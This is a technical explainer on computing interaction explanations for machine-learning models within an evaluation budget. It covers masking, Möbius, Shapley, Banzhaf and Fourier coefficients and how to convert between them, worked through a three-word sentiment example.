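# Limiting interaction order and grouping input features to fit an evaluation budget

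## What an interaction explanation measures and why its cost grows so fast

An interaction explanation describes how combinations of input features jointly change a machine-learning model's output. The features may be the words of a sentence, the patches of an image or the columns of a table. Feature attribution, the more familiar kind of explanation, gives each feature one score. This is enough when features act separately, but not for a sentence like "Her acting never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" are both negative words but together express praise. An interaction explanation adds scores for pairs, triples and larger sets, so the joint effect of "never" and "fails" gets its own score.

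The computation grows with the number of feature sets, which doubles with each added feature. Beyond about 20 to 25 features, a complete explanation is infeasible.

### Masking and the value function

Most of these explanations come from removing part of the input, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 such methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. Three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which output to measure, and how to summarize the results.

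Most models cannot run on an input with a missing feature, so explanation methods simulate removal, which is called masking. In text, they usually replace the word with a neutral placeholder. For images, some methods set the removed pixels to zero and others blur them. For tables, a common approach is to average the model's output over other values the column could have taken.

The model output being explained must be a single number. For a classifier, this is often the logit, a class's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Generated text has no such obvious number, so *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. It takes the model's answer to the intact input and computes how improbable that same answer becomes when parts of the input are missing.

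The rest of the vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups create and divide a joint gain. A player is a unit that is kept or masked as a whole, for now a single feature. A coalition is a set of players kept in the input while the rest are masked. The value function v assigns a number to each coalition S by running the model on the masked input, and each such computation is an evaluation. Butler and colleagues use the example "The sequel truly elevated the original", where the coalition {1, 2, 5, 6} keeps "The sequel" and "the original" and masks the two words between them. The closely related *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead uses S for the set of masked words, so a formula copied from one paper into the other will be wrong.

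The value function depends on both the model and the masking rule. For example, blurring an image patch and blacking it out can give different values for the same coalition. Every interaction score is computed from these values, so it also depends on the masking rule.

### Why the number of evaluations explodes

Each of n players is either in a coalition or out of it, so there are 2^n possible coalitions. That is 8 for three players, 1,024 for ten and just over a million for twenty.

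This arithmetic holds for any value function, whatever the players are. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), the players are requests that a language model serves together, and v(S) is the energy needed to serve only the requests in S. Each coalition needs a separate run on the hardware, except the empty one, which uses no energy. Eight requests therefore need 255 runs, and 32 requests need about 4.3 billion. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes the same growth in interpretability when the players are training examples or a model's internal components instead of input features.

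Good engineering helps only a little. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with financial forecasting systems, works out how many runs an exact calculation needs. If the program stores and reuses each result, it never runs a coalition twice, so n players need at most 2^n runs. Running the coalitions in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of runs. The additions and subtractions that follow take little computation by comparison. The main constraint is the number of evaluations, as Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) also stress in *SHAP-IQ*. Even a thousand times as many evaluations would allow only about ten more players.

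*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features, enough for the words in a long sentence or the patches in a coarse image grid. For a prompt of 8,000 words, the count would be 2^8000, which has more than 2,400 digits.

### A three-word example

In this invented example of the definitions, the players are the words never (1), fails (2) and impress (3), and v is a sentiment score, positive for praise and negative for criticism. In the table, v(12) is short for v({1, 2}), and likewise for the other sets.

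| Words kept | Value |
|---|---|
| none | v(∅) = 0 |
| never | v(1) = −1 |
| fails | v(2) = −2 |
| impress | v(3) = 2 |
| never, fails | v(12) = 1 |
| never, impress | v(13) = −2 |
| fails, impress | v(23) = −2 |
| never, fails, impress | v(123) = 4 |

A real model shows the same pattern as the invented example. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, gave the full sentence about the acting to a version of BERT, a language model, trained to judge film reviews. The intact sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96. In the invented example, removing "never" lowers the value from 4 to −2.

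### Möbius coefficients

The eight values record what happens under each mask, but they do not yet separate the effect of a pair from the effects of its two words. For that one needs the Möbius coefficient m(S), the amount that a set adds to the value when all its members are present, beyond what its subsets add:

m(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of players in S. The alternating signs prevent double counting. In practice it is easier to start with the smallest sets and work up, subtracting from each set's value the effects already computed for its smaller subsets.

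For single words there is nothing to subtract except v(∅), which is 0:

- m(1) = −1
- m(2) = −2
- m(3) = 2

For a pair, one takes the joint value and removes the two single effects:

- m(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) = 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4
- m(13) = v(13) − v(1) − v(3) + v(∅) = −2 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −3
- m(23) = v(23) − v(2) − v(3) + v(∅) = −2 + 2 − 2 + 0 = −2

For the triple, the formula gives

- m(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅) = 4 − 1 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 + 2 − 0 = 6

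Subtraction gives the same result. The six smaller coefficients add up to −2 and the actual value of the phrase is 4, so the difference is 6.

The number of players in an interaction is its order. The example has three coefficients of order 1, three of order 2 and one of order 3, plus m(∅) = v(∅) = 0 for the empty set. A positive coefficient means that the set raises the score by more than its parts would. The effects of "never" and "fails" add up to −3, but the pair scores 1, so its coefficient is 4. The coefficient of −3 for "never" and "impress" is ordinary negation. Of the 6 for all three words, five points cancel the two negations, −3 and −2, which no longer make sense once both negative words are present, and the remaining point is a net gain. A high-order coefficient often partly corrects for lower-order ones in this way, so it would be a mistake to read the 6 as a free-standing "meaning"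 of the three words.

To get back from coefficients to values, one adds up the coefficients of all sets that lie inside the coalition:

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m(T)

For "never impress" this gives −1 + 2 − 3 = −2, as in the table. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each coefficient as an AND relation, which counts in full when every member of its set is present and drops out when any member is masked. Masking "never" therefore removes m(1), m(12), m(13) and m(123), which sum to 6, the drop from 4 to −2.

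*On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces the idea to the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1959 called these quantities dividends. A coalition's dividend is what remains of its value after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within it, and it can be negative. Some papers still use that name.

The 2^n coefficients carry the same information as the 2^n values, so rewriting v in this form saves no evaluations. It does help us see which parts of the value function we could leave out. Other coefficient systems, such as Fourier coefficients, arrange the same information differently.

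The interaction of "never" and "fails" also depends on which other words are kept. The coefficient m(12) = 4 describes the pair with everything else masked, but the pair can also be measured with "impress" kept. Under the general rule given by Fumagalli and colleagues, the interaction is the joint effect of adding both players to a coalition, minus the effect of adding each alone. Starting from "impress", the joint effect is 4 − 2 = 2 and the single effects are −4 and −4, so the interaction is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10, which equals m(12) + m(123). The pair interacts far more strongly when there is a verb for the double negative to act on. An interaction index scores sets of players, and many indices do so by taking a weighted average over contexts like these two. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats a family of indices that differ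 only in the weights.

### The Shapley value and what it hides

Most users of feature attribution never see any of these coefficients. They see one number per feature, very often the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's position in a game, and derived it from three axioms in a paper that Cambridge University Press later put online as *A value for n-person games* (2009). The usual definition lets the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what a given player adds on joining. Harsanyi showed that one arrives at the same numbers by splitting each coefficient equally among the members of its set:

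φ(i) = Σ_{S∋i} m(S) / |S|

The sum covers every set S that contains player i. A single-player coefficient goes entirely to that player, a pair's coefficient splits in half, and a triple's splits in three. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives the same weighting, in which a term counts for less in any one player's score the higher its order. For the three words:

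- φ(1) = −1 + 4/2 − 3/2 + 6/3 = 1.5
- φ(2) = −2 + 4/2 − 2/2 + 6/3 = 1
- φ(3) = 2 − 3/2 − 2/2 + 6/3 = 1.5

They add up to 4, the value of the whole phrase. This property, called efficiency, is a good part of the Shapley value's appeal, because no value is left over or counted twice.

All three words now appear mildly positive, and "never" appears to matter exactly as much as "impress", so the double negative is no longer visible. Averaging over orders hides it. "Never" adds 6 when it joins last but subtracts 4 when it joins right after "impress". Across the six possible orders, its contributions are −1, −1, 3, 6, −4 and 6, and their average of 1.5 matches none of them.

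We can see what is lost by using the three scores to predict the masked inputs. If the words' contributions of 1.5, 1 and 1.5 simply added up, "never impress" would score 3 and "fails impress" would score 2.5, but both score −2. An additive model with those three word scores would have the same Shapley values as the example, so we cannot distinguish the two from Shapley values alone. The problem also occurs in practice. Kang and colleagues report that single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails" in the sentence about the acting, whereas a method that allows for interactions identifies the pair.

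The Shapley value is still a valid and consistent method of fair division, but someone who wants to know what the model will do when a word is removed needs a different measure.

### Three ways to cut the cost

Reporting fewer numbers does not by itself reduce the number of evaluations. There are only n exact Shapley values, but computing them takes all 2^n evaluations when nothing is known about the value function. We can use fewer evaluations by asking a smaller question, or by relying on some regularity in the value function that makes most coalitions unnecessary. *Learning to Understand*, by Kang and colleagues, gives evidence of such regularity. On tasks with about 20 features, few enough to compute every coefficient, a few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were enough to reproduce the model's output almost perfectly.

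There are three basic reductions, and they can be combined. The first is to explain only low-order effects, such as those of single players and pairs. The explanation then doesn't separately show effects that need more players than the limit allows, such as the 6 that belongs to "never fails impress" as a whole.

One can reduce the number of players by merging features into groups before computing anything. Treating "never fails" as a single player reduces the example from eight coalitions to four, but the explanation then includes only the group's total value of 1, not the −1, −2 and 4 that add up to it.

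Alternatively, one can keep a small selection of coefficients of any order and treat the rest as zero. This loses the many small effects, along with any large one that the search for important sets misses.

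## Working out what a budget allows

Choosing among these reductions starts with how many evaluations the budget allows. Timing one masked run of the model and multiplying by the number of runs each evaluation needs gives the time per evaluation. The number of evaluations is the available time divided by that figure, or the available money divided by the price of that much computing time.

Timing a batch of a hundred masked inputs and dividing by a hundred is better than timing a single input, because most hardware processes many inputs at once. If a run takes 100 milliseconds on average and each evaluation needs one run, ten minutes allows 6,000 evaluations. A run time of 100 milliseconds is the slowest that Thies and colleagues assumed when they compared the running times of explanation methods.

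For tables, an evaluation often takes more than one run. The values that replace a masked column usually come from background samples, such as rows of the training data, and each sample needs its own run. Thies and colleagues averaged over 50 background samples for their larger tables. With 50 runs per evaluation, each evaluation takes five seconds, so ten minutes allows only 120 evaluations.

Sometimes one model call yields more than one evaluation. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, encodes the two separately before comparing them, so one can mask pictures and captions independently and score every combination. With one version of CLIP, Thies and colleagues got about 26,000 evaluations from 1,000 calls to the model. These evaluations reuse a much smaller set of masks, though, so they carry less information than 26,000 separate draws would.

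Each input has its own value function, so explaining 30 inputs means dividing the budget by 30. One should also hold back some evaluations to test the finished explanation on masks that were not used to fit it. Thies and colleagues used 1,000 test masks per input for CLIP, and Kang and colleagues used 10,000 in the SPEX experiments. For a single input, holding back 1,000 of the 6,000 evaluations leaves 5,000, which is the budget for the examples that follow.

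### Enumerating every coalition

No reduction is needed if the budget is at least 2^n, so that is the first thing to check. The 5,000 evaluations cover all 4,096 coalitions of 12 players, but 13 players need 8,192. Kang and colleagues allowed up to 21,504 evaluations for inputs of 12 to 36 features, which is enough to run every coalition of 14 features.

Researchers go further when they need exact values to test their methods against. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) enumerated all coalitions for real models with 8 to 16 features. Thies and colleagues (2026) did so for inputs of up to 25 features, or 33.6 million coalitions. For larger inputs to real models, they computed exact values only where the model's structure allowed a shortcut, as it does for decision trees and some graph neural networks. Enumerating all coalitions for one 25-feature input takes a little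 over nine hours at one millisecond per evaluation, and 39 days at 100 milliseconds.

### Counting the unknowns

An explanation limited to single players and pairs has n + n(n−1)/2 coefficients. Triples add another n(n−1)(n−2)/6.

| Players | Pairs | Singles and pairs | Triples | All up to order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 210 | 1,140 | 1,350 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1,275 | 19,600 | 20,875 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 161,700 | 166,750 |
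| 500 | 124,750 | 125,250 | 20,708,500 | 20,833,750 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500,500 | 166,167,000 | 166,667,500 |

Each evaluation gives one equation. In the three-word example, v(12) = 1 means that m(1) + m(2) + m(12) = 1. Without further assumptions, a fit needs at least as many equations as coefficients, so 5,000 evaluations can determine all single and pair coefficients for at most 99 players. With 99 players there are 4,950 of these coefficients, and with 100 there are 5,050. Including triples lowers the limit to 31 players, and adding fourth-order sets lowers it to 18.

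The three-word example shows that too few equations leave some coefficients undetermined. Suppose we want only the three single and three pair coefficients, and we have evaluated v(1), v(2), v(3), v(13) and v(123). The first four values give m(1) = −1, m(2) = −2, m(3) = 2 and m(13) = −3. The last gives only m(12) + m(23) = 8, so splits of 8 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 8 all fit the data equally well.

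Adding v(12) = 1 gives us six equations for six unknowns. The solution has m(12) = 4 and m(23) = 4 and reproduces all six values exactly, but the true m(23) is −2. The fit has no term for the triple, so the triple's 6 was added to the coefficient of "fails" and "impress". We can detect the error only with a seventh evaluation, v(23), which is −2 where the fit predicts 4.

Random noise in the values leaks into the coefficients in the same way, which makes 99 players a ceiling and a poor target. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, give a condition for a good fit. They use least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the total squared error. Let p be the number of unknowns. To get within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible error with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to take a number of evaluations proportional to

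p·log(p/δ) + p/(εδ)

if one samples the coalitions by a suitable rule. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the last term alone comes to 100 evaluations per unknown, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the same researchers started their own fits at budgets barely above p.

Even a modest margin, however, greatly reduces the number of players a budget can cover. At ten evaluations per coefficient, 5,000 evaluations support singles and pairs for 31 players, compared with 99 at one evaluation per coefficient. A 50-word review has 1,275 such coefficients, so the same budget allows about four evaluations for each.

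A fit can include only some of the interactions of a given order. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues fitted half of the triples when the budget was too small for all of them, and their Shapley value estimates still improved. Someone who needs only Shapley values can often leave out the pairs by sampling each coalition together with its complement, which keeps exactly the players the first one removed. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that a fit of single players then returns exactly the same Shapley values as a fit that includes all pairs, provided there are enough evaluations to run both. The single-player fit gives no pair scores, but for the 50-word review it can run on 51 evaluations, while the fit with pairs needs more than 1,275.

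### The arithmetic after the evaluations

Once the evaluations are done, solving the equations by least squares takes on the order of m·p² + p³ steps for p unknowns and m evaluations. For singles and pairs in the 50-word review, this is about 10 billion steps, or a tenth of a second on a machine that does 100 billion steps per second. For singles and pairs among 500 players, with two evaluations per unknown, the same machine would need about 16 hours and some 250 gigabytes of memory to hold the equations. At a fixed number of evaluations, doubling the number of players makes the m·p² part about 16 times as large for pairs and 64 times as large for triples.

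The extra time a higher-order fit takes is more noticeable when the model runs quickly. When Fumagalli and colleagues explained a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, the model calls took so much of the time that the choice of fit hardly affected the total. With decision trees, which run almost instantly, third- and fourth-order fits took visibly longer than the simpler ones.

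Thies and colleagues avoid most of this arithmetic with ProxySHAP, which trains a surrogate made of decision trees on the sampled evaluations. Training takes roughly m·log m steps, and the surrogate does not need a separate unknown for every possible set. But an optional second stage, which corrects the surrogate's errors, requires a calculation for every set of interest. On CLIP inputs with about 60 to 72 players, this correction made the computation take about ten times as long and did not improve the result.

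### Variance of sampled interactions

That correction is also limited by variance. It estimates each interaction as a weighted average of sampled values, and variance measures how much that estimate changes from one random sample to another.

Thies and colleagues derived a bound on this variance for the Shapley interaction index, which averages a set's interaction over contexts of every size and gives each size the same total weight. Their estimator, called maximum sample reuse, uses every sampled value for every interaction. The sampling first picks a coalition size at random and then a coalition of that size. For an interaction of order k ≥ 2, the variance is then at most proportional to

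B²·n^(k−1) / m

where B is the largest absolute value that v takes. For single players, log n replaces n^(k−1).

The growth with n comes from coalitions that are rarely drawn but have large weights. With 100 players, measuring a pair's interaction in an otherwise empty input requires the coalition that contains only that pair. The index gives this context a weight of 1/99, but the sampling draws the coalition only about once in 500,000 tries. To compensate, the estimator multiplies the coalition's value by 5,050 when it is drawn. Most samples therefore miss the coalition, and an occasional sample overshoots by a wide margin. For a triple, the corresponding coalition is drawn even less often.

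In the worst case, the variance grows as fast as the bound. Thies and colleagues show that this happens even for a value function that gives every coalition the same nonzero value and so has no interactions. To keep the bound the same when going from 20 to 100 players, pairs need five times as many evaluations and triples need 25 times as many. Halving the typical error multiplies the number of evaluations by another four.

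ProxySHAP reduces B. It computes the surrogate's interactions exactly and uses sampling only for the residual, the part of the output that the surrogate does not capture. If the surrogate's largest error is a tenth of the largest value, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The theorem does not strictly cover this use, because ProxySHAP trains the surrogate and estimates the residual from the same evaluations, though reusing them worked better in the experiments.

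Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when n is below 30 or when m is far above n^(k−1). For the 50-word review, n^(k−1) is 50 for pairs and 2,500 for triples, so a budget of 5,000 is 100 times the value for pairs but only twice the value for triples. "Far above" is vague, and in their experiments on medium-sized inputs the condition held only at budgets above 10,000. Even for pairs, then, it would be wise to compare the corrected and uncorrected versions on the held-back masks.

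The rule is a guide to when the correction is likely to help, not a limit on input size. Without the correction, one uses the surrogate's own interactions and accepts whatever bias they have. Thies and colleagues used this uncorrected method to estimate pair interactions for tables with as many as 1,776 columns.

Estimating a different quantity can also greatly reduce the variance. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, and under the same sampling its variance grows only as 4^k·√n/m. If the set of interest is already known, one can sample coalitions in proportion to their weight for that set, which keeps the variance at or below 4^k·B²/m for any number of players. Because this sampling suits only the chosen set, it is useful for checking a suspected interaction but not for finding unknown ones.

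### Input sizes reached in practice

In the SPEX experiments, Kang and colleagues grouped inputs by length, with inputs in each group about twice as long as those in the one before, and ran each method up to the longest group where it remained feasible. The table below gives the length ceilings for regression-based indices, which fit a coefficient to every set of features up to a chosen order. It also gives the number of unknowns at each ceiling and at the upper end of the next group, along with the number of evaluations the experiments allowed at that length.

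| Highest order | Longest inputs completed | Unknowns there | Unknowns at end of next group | Evaluations allowed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 features | 2,016 | 8,128 (127 features) | 31,488 |
| 3 | 31 features | 4,991 | 41,727 (63 features) | 27,648 |
| 4 | 15 features | 1,940 | 36,456 (31 features) | 21,504 |

For orders 3 and 4, the longest inputs in the next group would have had more unknowns than evaluations. For pairs, there would have been almost four evaluations per unknown, so too few evaluations cannot explain why the pair methods stopped at 63. Kang and colleagues attribute the ceilings to the amount of computation required. The ceilings are best read as limits of particular programs on particular machines, and a faster solver might well raise the ceiling for pairs.

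The Shapley-Taylor index, another way to score sets up to a chosen order, did worse. Kang and colleagues estimated it by sampling. On two question-answering tasks, DROP and HotpotQA, with a language model of three billion parameters, the sampling did not finish within thirty minutes. On film reviews, with a much smaller model, it did finish, but for reviews of 16 to 31 words the third-order scores predicted the output far worse than a constant would have. Finishing within the time limit therefore doesn't show that the budget was large enough.

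### Software settings

Several of these methods are available in shapiq, an open-source library for Shapley interactions. One is KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP, a widely used sampling method for Shapley values, to interactions. It takes the highest order and the budget as separate inputs, so the user has to check that they are compatible. With 50 players and a budget of 5,000 evaluations, an order of 2 is reasonable, but an order of 3 requires estimating about four times as many coefficients as there are evaluations.

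The default sampling rules also differ. Fumagalli and colleagues propose that KernelSHAP-IQ sample very small and very large coalitions more often than medium-sized ones, while the *PolySHAP* experiments sampled all sizes equally often. Thies and colleagues tried both rules with ProxySHAP and found no systematic difference, so the sampling rule deserves less attention than the interaction order and the budget.

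A surrogate's settings matter too. ProxySHAP's standard configuration uses 100 decision trees, each up to six splits deep. For tables with more than 1,000 columns, Thies and colleagues used 2,000 trees only three splits deep, with a lower learning rate and stronger regularization, and got clearly better results at every budget they tried. A tree with three levels of splits cannot represent an interaction of more than three players, so the change also limits the explanation to third-order interactions at most.

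### Models behind a paid interface

When the model is available only through a paid interface, the budget depends on the price per request instead of running time. Providers typically charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. A masked prompt costs about as much as the original because a placeholder usually replaces each masked word. At an assumed price of one dollar per million input tokens, 5,000 evaluations of a 1,000-token prompt cost five dollars.

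If the players are words, going from 100 words to 1,000 multiplies the number of single and pair coefficients by about 100 and the price of each request by about ten, so one evaluation per coefficient costs about 1,000 times as much in total. Waiting time is less of a problem than cost, because methods that fix all their masks in advance, as SPEX does, can send many requests at once, up to the provider's rate limit.

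The interface must also return a number that can serve as the value. Kang and colleagues got one from GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, using a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. They told the model to answer only "True" or "False" and used the difference between the two words' log-probabilities as v. Each mask then needs only one request with a one-word answer.

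If the interface returns only text, one has to estimate the probability of an answer by repeating the request and counting the answers. The model in this experiment gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time, so a single reply would have been an unreliable measure even of the unmasked prompt. For a probability near one half, reducing the standard error to five percentage points takes 100 requests. At that precision, 5,000 requests allow only 50 evaluations, enough to evaluate every coalition of five players.

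## Converting between Möbius, Fourier and Shapley-type coefficients

The methods that fit a given budget estimate different kinds of coefficients. Thies and colleagues point out that a least-squares fit of singles and pairs gives the Möbius coefficients of the fitted function. SPEX and ProxySPEX estimate Fourier coefficients, which are more stable when the values contain errors. Readers may want another kind, such as one averaged score for each pair of words. All these coefficients describe the same value function, so one can convert between them by arithmetic, without running the model again.

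The formulas below apply to indices that do not depend on the chosen maximum order. Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor scores change with that order, so they need separate formulas.

### Why one pair has several scores

In the three-word example, "never" and "impress" have a Möbius coefficient of −3 but a Shapley interaction of 0. Both numbers are correct, because the interaction between the two words depends on whether "fails" is present. The Möbius coefficient measures the interaction with "fails" absent, while the Shapley interaction averages it over both cases.

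With "fails" masked, the interaction is −3, which reflects the ordinary negation in "never impress". With "fails" present, it is v(123) − v(12) − v(23) + v(2) = 4 − 1 + 2 − 2 = 3, because "never" now turns a negative phrase into praise. The Möbius coefficient is the first value, −3, and the Shapley interaction is the average of the two, 0. A Shapley interaction of 0 therefore does not show that two words act separately, since strong effects of opposite sign can cancel.

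*Faith-Shap* (2022) describes both the Shapley and the Banzhaf interaction index as weighted averages over such contexts. The Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight, while the Shapley index gives every context size the same total weight. *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, 2000) interprets these weights as the probabilities of drawing each context at random. Grabisch and Roubens derived both indices from axioms in 1999.

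A pair among three players has only two contexts, one of each size, so the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices agree. For a single word, the two values can differ. The word "never" has four contributions: −1, 3, −4 and 6. Its Banzhaf value is their average, 1. Its Shapley value is 1.5 because the first and last contributions get twice the weight of the other two.

The gap between the weights widens quickly with the number of players. For a pair among 12 players, the empty context has a weight of 1/1,024 in the Banzhaf index and 1/11 in the Shapley index. The Shapley index therefore depends much more on how the model behaves when almost everything or almost nothing is masked.

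### From Möbius coefficients to Shapley and Banzhaf interactions

Given the Möbius coefficients, the Shapley interaction I(S) and the Banzhaf interaction B(S) are

I(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

B(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} 2^{|S|−|T|} m(T)

Both sums run over every set T that contains S, including S itself. The weights come from averaging over contexts, because m(T) affects the interaction of S only in contexts that contain the other |T| − |S| members of T. If each player outside S is present independently with probability x, all of those members are present with probability x^(|T|−|S|).

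Setting x to 1/2 makes every context equally likely and gives the Banzhaf weight. Drawing x at random between 0 and 1 makes every context size equally likely, and the average of x^(|T|−|S|) is then 1/(|T| − |S| + 1), the Shapley weight. Grabisch and colleagues use this approach to describe several systems in one framework. For "never" and "impress", the average interaction at a given x is −3 + 6x. Each index summarizes this line differently, with the Banzhaf index taking its value at x = 1/2 and the Shapley index taking its average over x from 0 to 1.

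| Players | Average effect at x | x = 0 (Möbius) | x = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | Average over x (Shapley) | x = 1 (all others present) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 4 + 6x | 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| never, impress | −3 + 6x | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| fails, impress | −2 + 6x | −2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| never | −1 + x + 6x² | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

The last column describes the intact input, so it shows how two words interact in the sentence as written. It is the unweighted sum of m(T) over all sets T that contain S, which Grabisch and colleagues call the co-Möbius representation.

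For the pairs, the formulas give I(12) = 4 + 6/2 = 7, I(13) = −3 + 6/2 = 0 and I(23) = −2 + 6/2 = 1. The triple has no proper supersets, so I(123) = m(123) = 6. For a single player, the Shapley formula reduces to Harsanyi's equal split.

### Fourier coefficients

The Fourier system builds the value function from parity functions. The parity function of a set T equals 1 when an even number of T's members are present and −1 when an odd number are. With S again standing for the players kept in the input,

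v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S∩T|} F(T)

F(T) = 2^{−n} Σ_S (−1)^{|S∩T|} v(S)

The second formula averages the value over all coalitions, with a minus sign when the number of members present is odd. This equals half the difference between the average value when that number is even and the average value when it is odd.

For "never" and "fails", the even cases are the coalitions that contain both words or neither. Their values are 0, 2, 1 and 4, with an average of 1.75. The odd cases have values of −1, −2, −2 and −2, with an average of −1.75. F(12) is half the difference between these averages, which is 1.75. The model's score is higher when both words are present or both are absent, which is consistent with a double negative.

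An absent word counts as "even", so a word that raises the score on average has a negative Fourier coefficient. For example, the average value is −0.5 without "never" and 0.5 with it, so F(1) = −0.5.

| Set | Möbius m | Shapley I | Banzhaf B | Fourier F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| fails | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| impress | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
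| never, fails | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.75 |
| never, impress | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, impress | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| never, fails, impress | 6 | 6 | 6 | −0.75 |

The entries for the empty set are averages of the value function. B(∅) and F(∅) weight all eight coalitions equally, and I(∅) gives each coalition size the same total weight.

The Fourier system is built from parity functions. Any two different parity functions agree on half of all coalitions and disagree on the other half, so their product averages to zero, which makes them orthogonal. The Möbius system is built from functions that equal 1 when a whole set is present and 0 otherwise. Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and transforms of set functions*, shows with two players that these are not orthogonal. The product of the functions for the two single players averages to 1/4, because both players are present in a quarter of the coalitions.

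Because the Fourier basis is orthogonal, the squared Fourier coefficients, excluding the empty set's, add up to the variance of v over random masks (Parseval's identity). Each squared coefficient is therefore the amount of variance its set contributes. In the example, both the sum and the variance equal 4.25. The pair "Never" and "fails" contributes 1.75², or about 3.06, which is 72% of the total. The variance can't be divided among the Möbius coefficients in this way because their contributions overlap.

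These squares are closely related to the Sobol' indices used in sensitivity analysis, which divide a model's variance among its inputs and their combinations. The multilinear extension fills in the values between coalitions by letting each player's presence vary continuously from 0 to 1. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, prove that for this extension, the Sobol' index of a set S of s players is F(S)²/3^s before division by the total variance.

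### Deriving the conversions from Fourier coefficients

The conversion to Möbius coefficients follows from rewriting the parity function as a product. Let x_i be 1 if player i is present and 0 if not. The factor 1 − 2x_i is then −1 for a player who is present and 1 for one who is absent, so multiplying these factors over all members of T gives the parity function of T. For "never" and "fails" the product is

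(1 − 2x_1)(1 − 2x_2) = 1 − 2x_1 − 2x_2 + 4x_1x_2

In general, expanding the parity function of T gives one term for every subset S of T, equal to (−2)^{|S|} times the product of the x_i with i in S. We then substitute this expansion into v = Σ_T F(T)·(parity function of T) and group the terms with the same product of x_i. Each set T that contains S contributes (−2)^{|S|}F(T) to the coefficient of the product over S.

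The Möbius expansion writes v as a sum of these same products, with m(S) in front of each, and there is only one way to do so. The two coefficients must therefore be equal:

m(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T⊇S} F(T)

For the first pair, this gives m(12) = 4 × (1.75 − 0.75) = 4. For "never" and "impress", it gives 4 × (0 − 0.75) = −3. The Fourier coefficient of "never" and "impress" is zero, so their Möbius coefficient comes entirely from the triple's Fourier coefficient.

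The product form also yields the Banzhaf interaction with little extra work. Measuring the interaction of S turns each factor that belongs to S into −2 and leaves the other factors of T as they were. At x = 1/2 every remaining factor 1 − 2x is zero, so only T = S survives:

B(S) = (−2)^{|S|} F(S)

A Banzhaf interaction is thus a rescaled Fourier coefficient, so computing it for a given set requires only that set's coefficient. Kang and colleagues derive the same formula in the SPEX paper by cancelling an alternating sum.

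For the Shapley interaction, one averages the remaining factors over x between 0 and 1 instead. With k factors left over, the average of (1 − 2x)^k is 1/(k + 1) when k is even and zero when k is odd. Only supersets whose order differs from |S| by an even number therefore count:

I(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ F(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), over T ⊇ S with |T| − |S| even

For "never" this is −2 × (−0.5 − 0.75/3) = 1.5, as before. The calculation does not include the pairs, so the coefficient of 1.75 for "never" and "fails", which accounts for 72% of the variance, does not affect any of the three Shapley values. This is why they did not show the double negative.

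The same cancellation helps explain why, with paired sampling, *PolySHAP* found the same Shapley values whether it fitted only single players or also included all pairs of players. The parity function of a pair of players takes the same value on a coalition and on its complement, so sampling the two together keeps the pair terms from affecting the single-player estimates.

### Converting back from an index

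The averages lose no information as long as one has the score of every set. From Banzhaf interactions, the Möbius coefficients are

m(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} (−1/2)^{|T|−|S|} B(T)

Grabisch and colleagues derive a similar sum over Shapley interactions, weighted by the Bernoulli numbers (1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30, ...). The weight for T depends on how many more players T has than S. For "never", the sum is 1.5 − (7 + 0)/2 + 6/6 = −1.

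An incomplete list of scores is not enough to recover the Möbius coefficients. If a program reports only single and pair scores, a reader who treats the missing triple score as zero gets m(12) = 7 instead of 4. Shapley values alone determine even less. Grabisch describes all value functions that share the same Shapley values, which can be obtained from any one of them by adding any combination of certain basis functions of order 2 and above. For three players with v(∅) = 0, that leaves four numbers undetermined.

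### The fast Möbius transform

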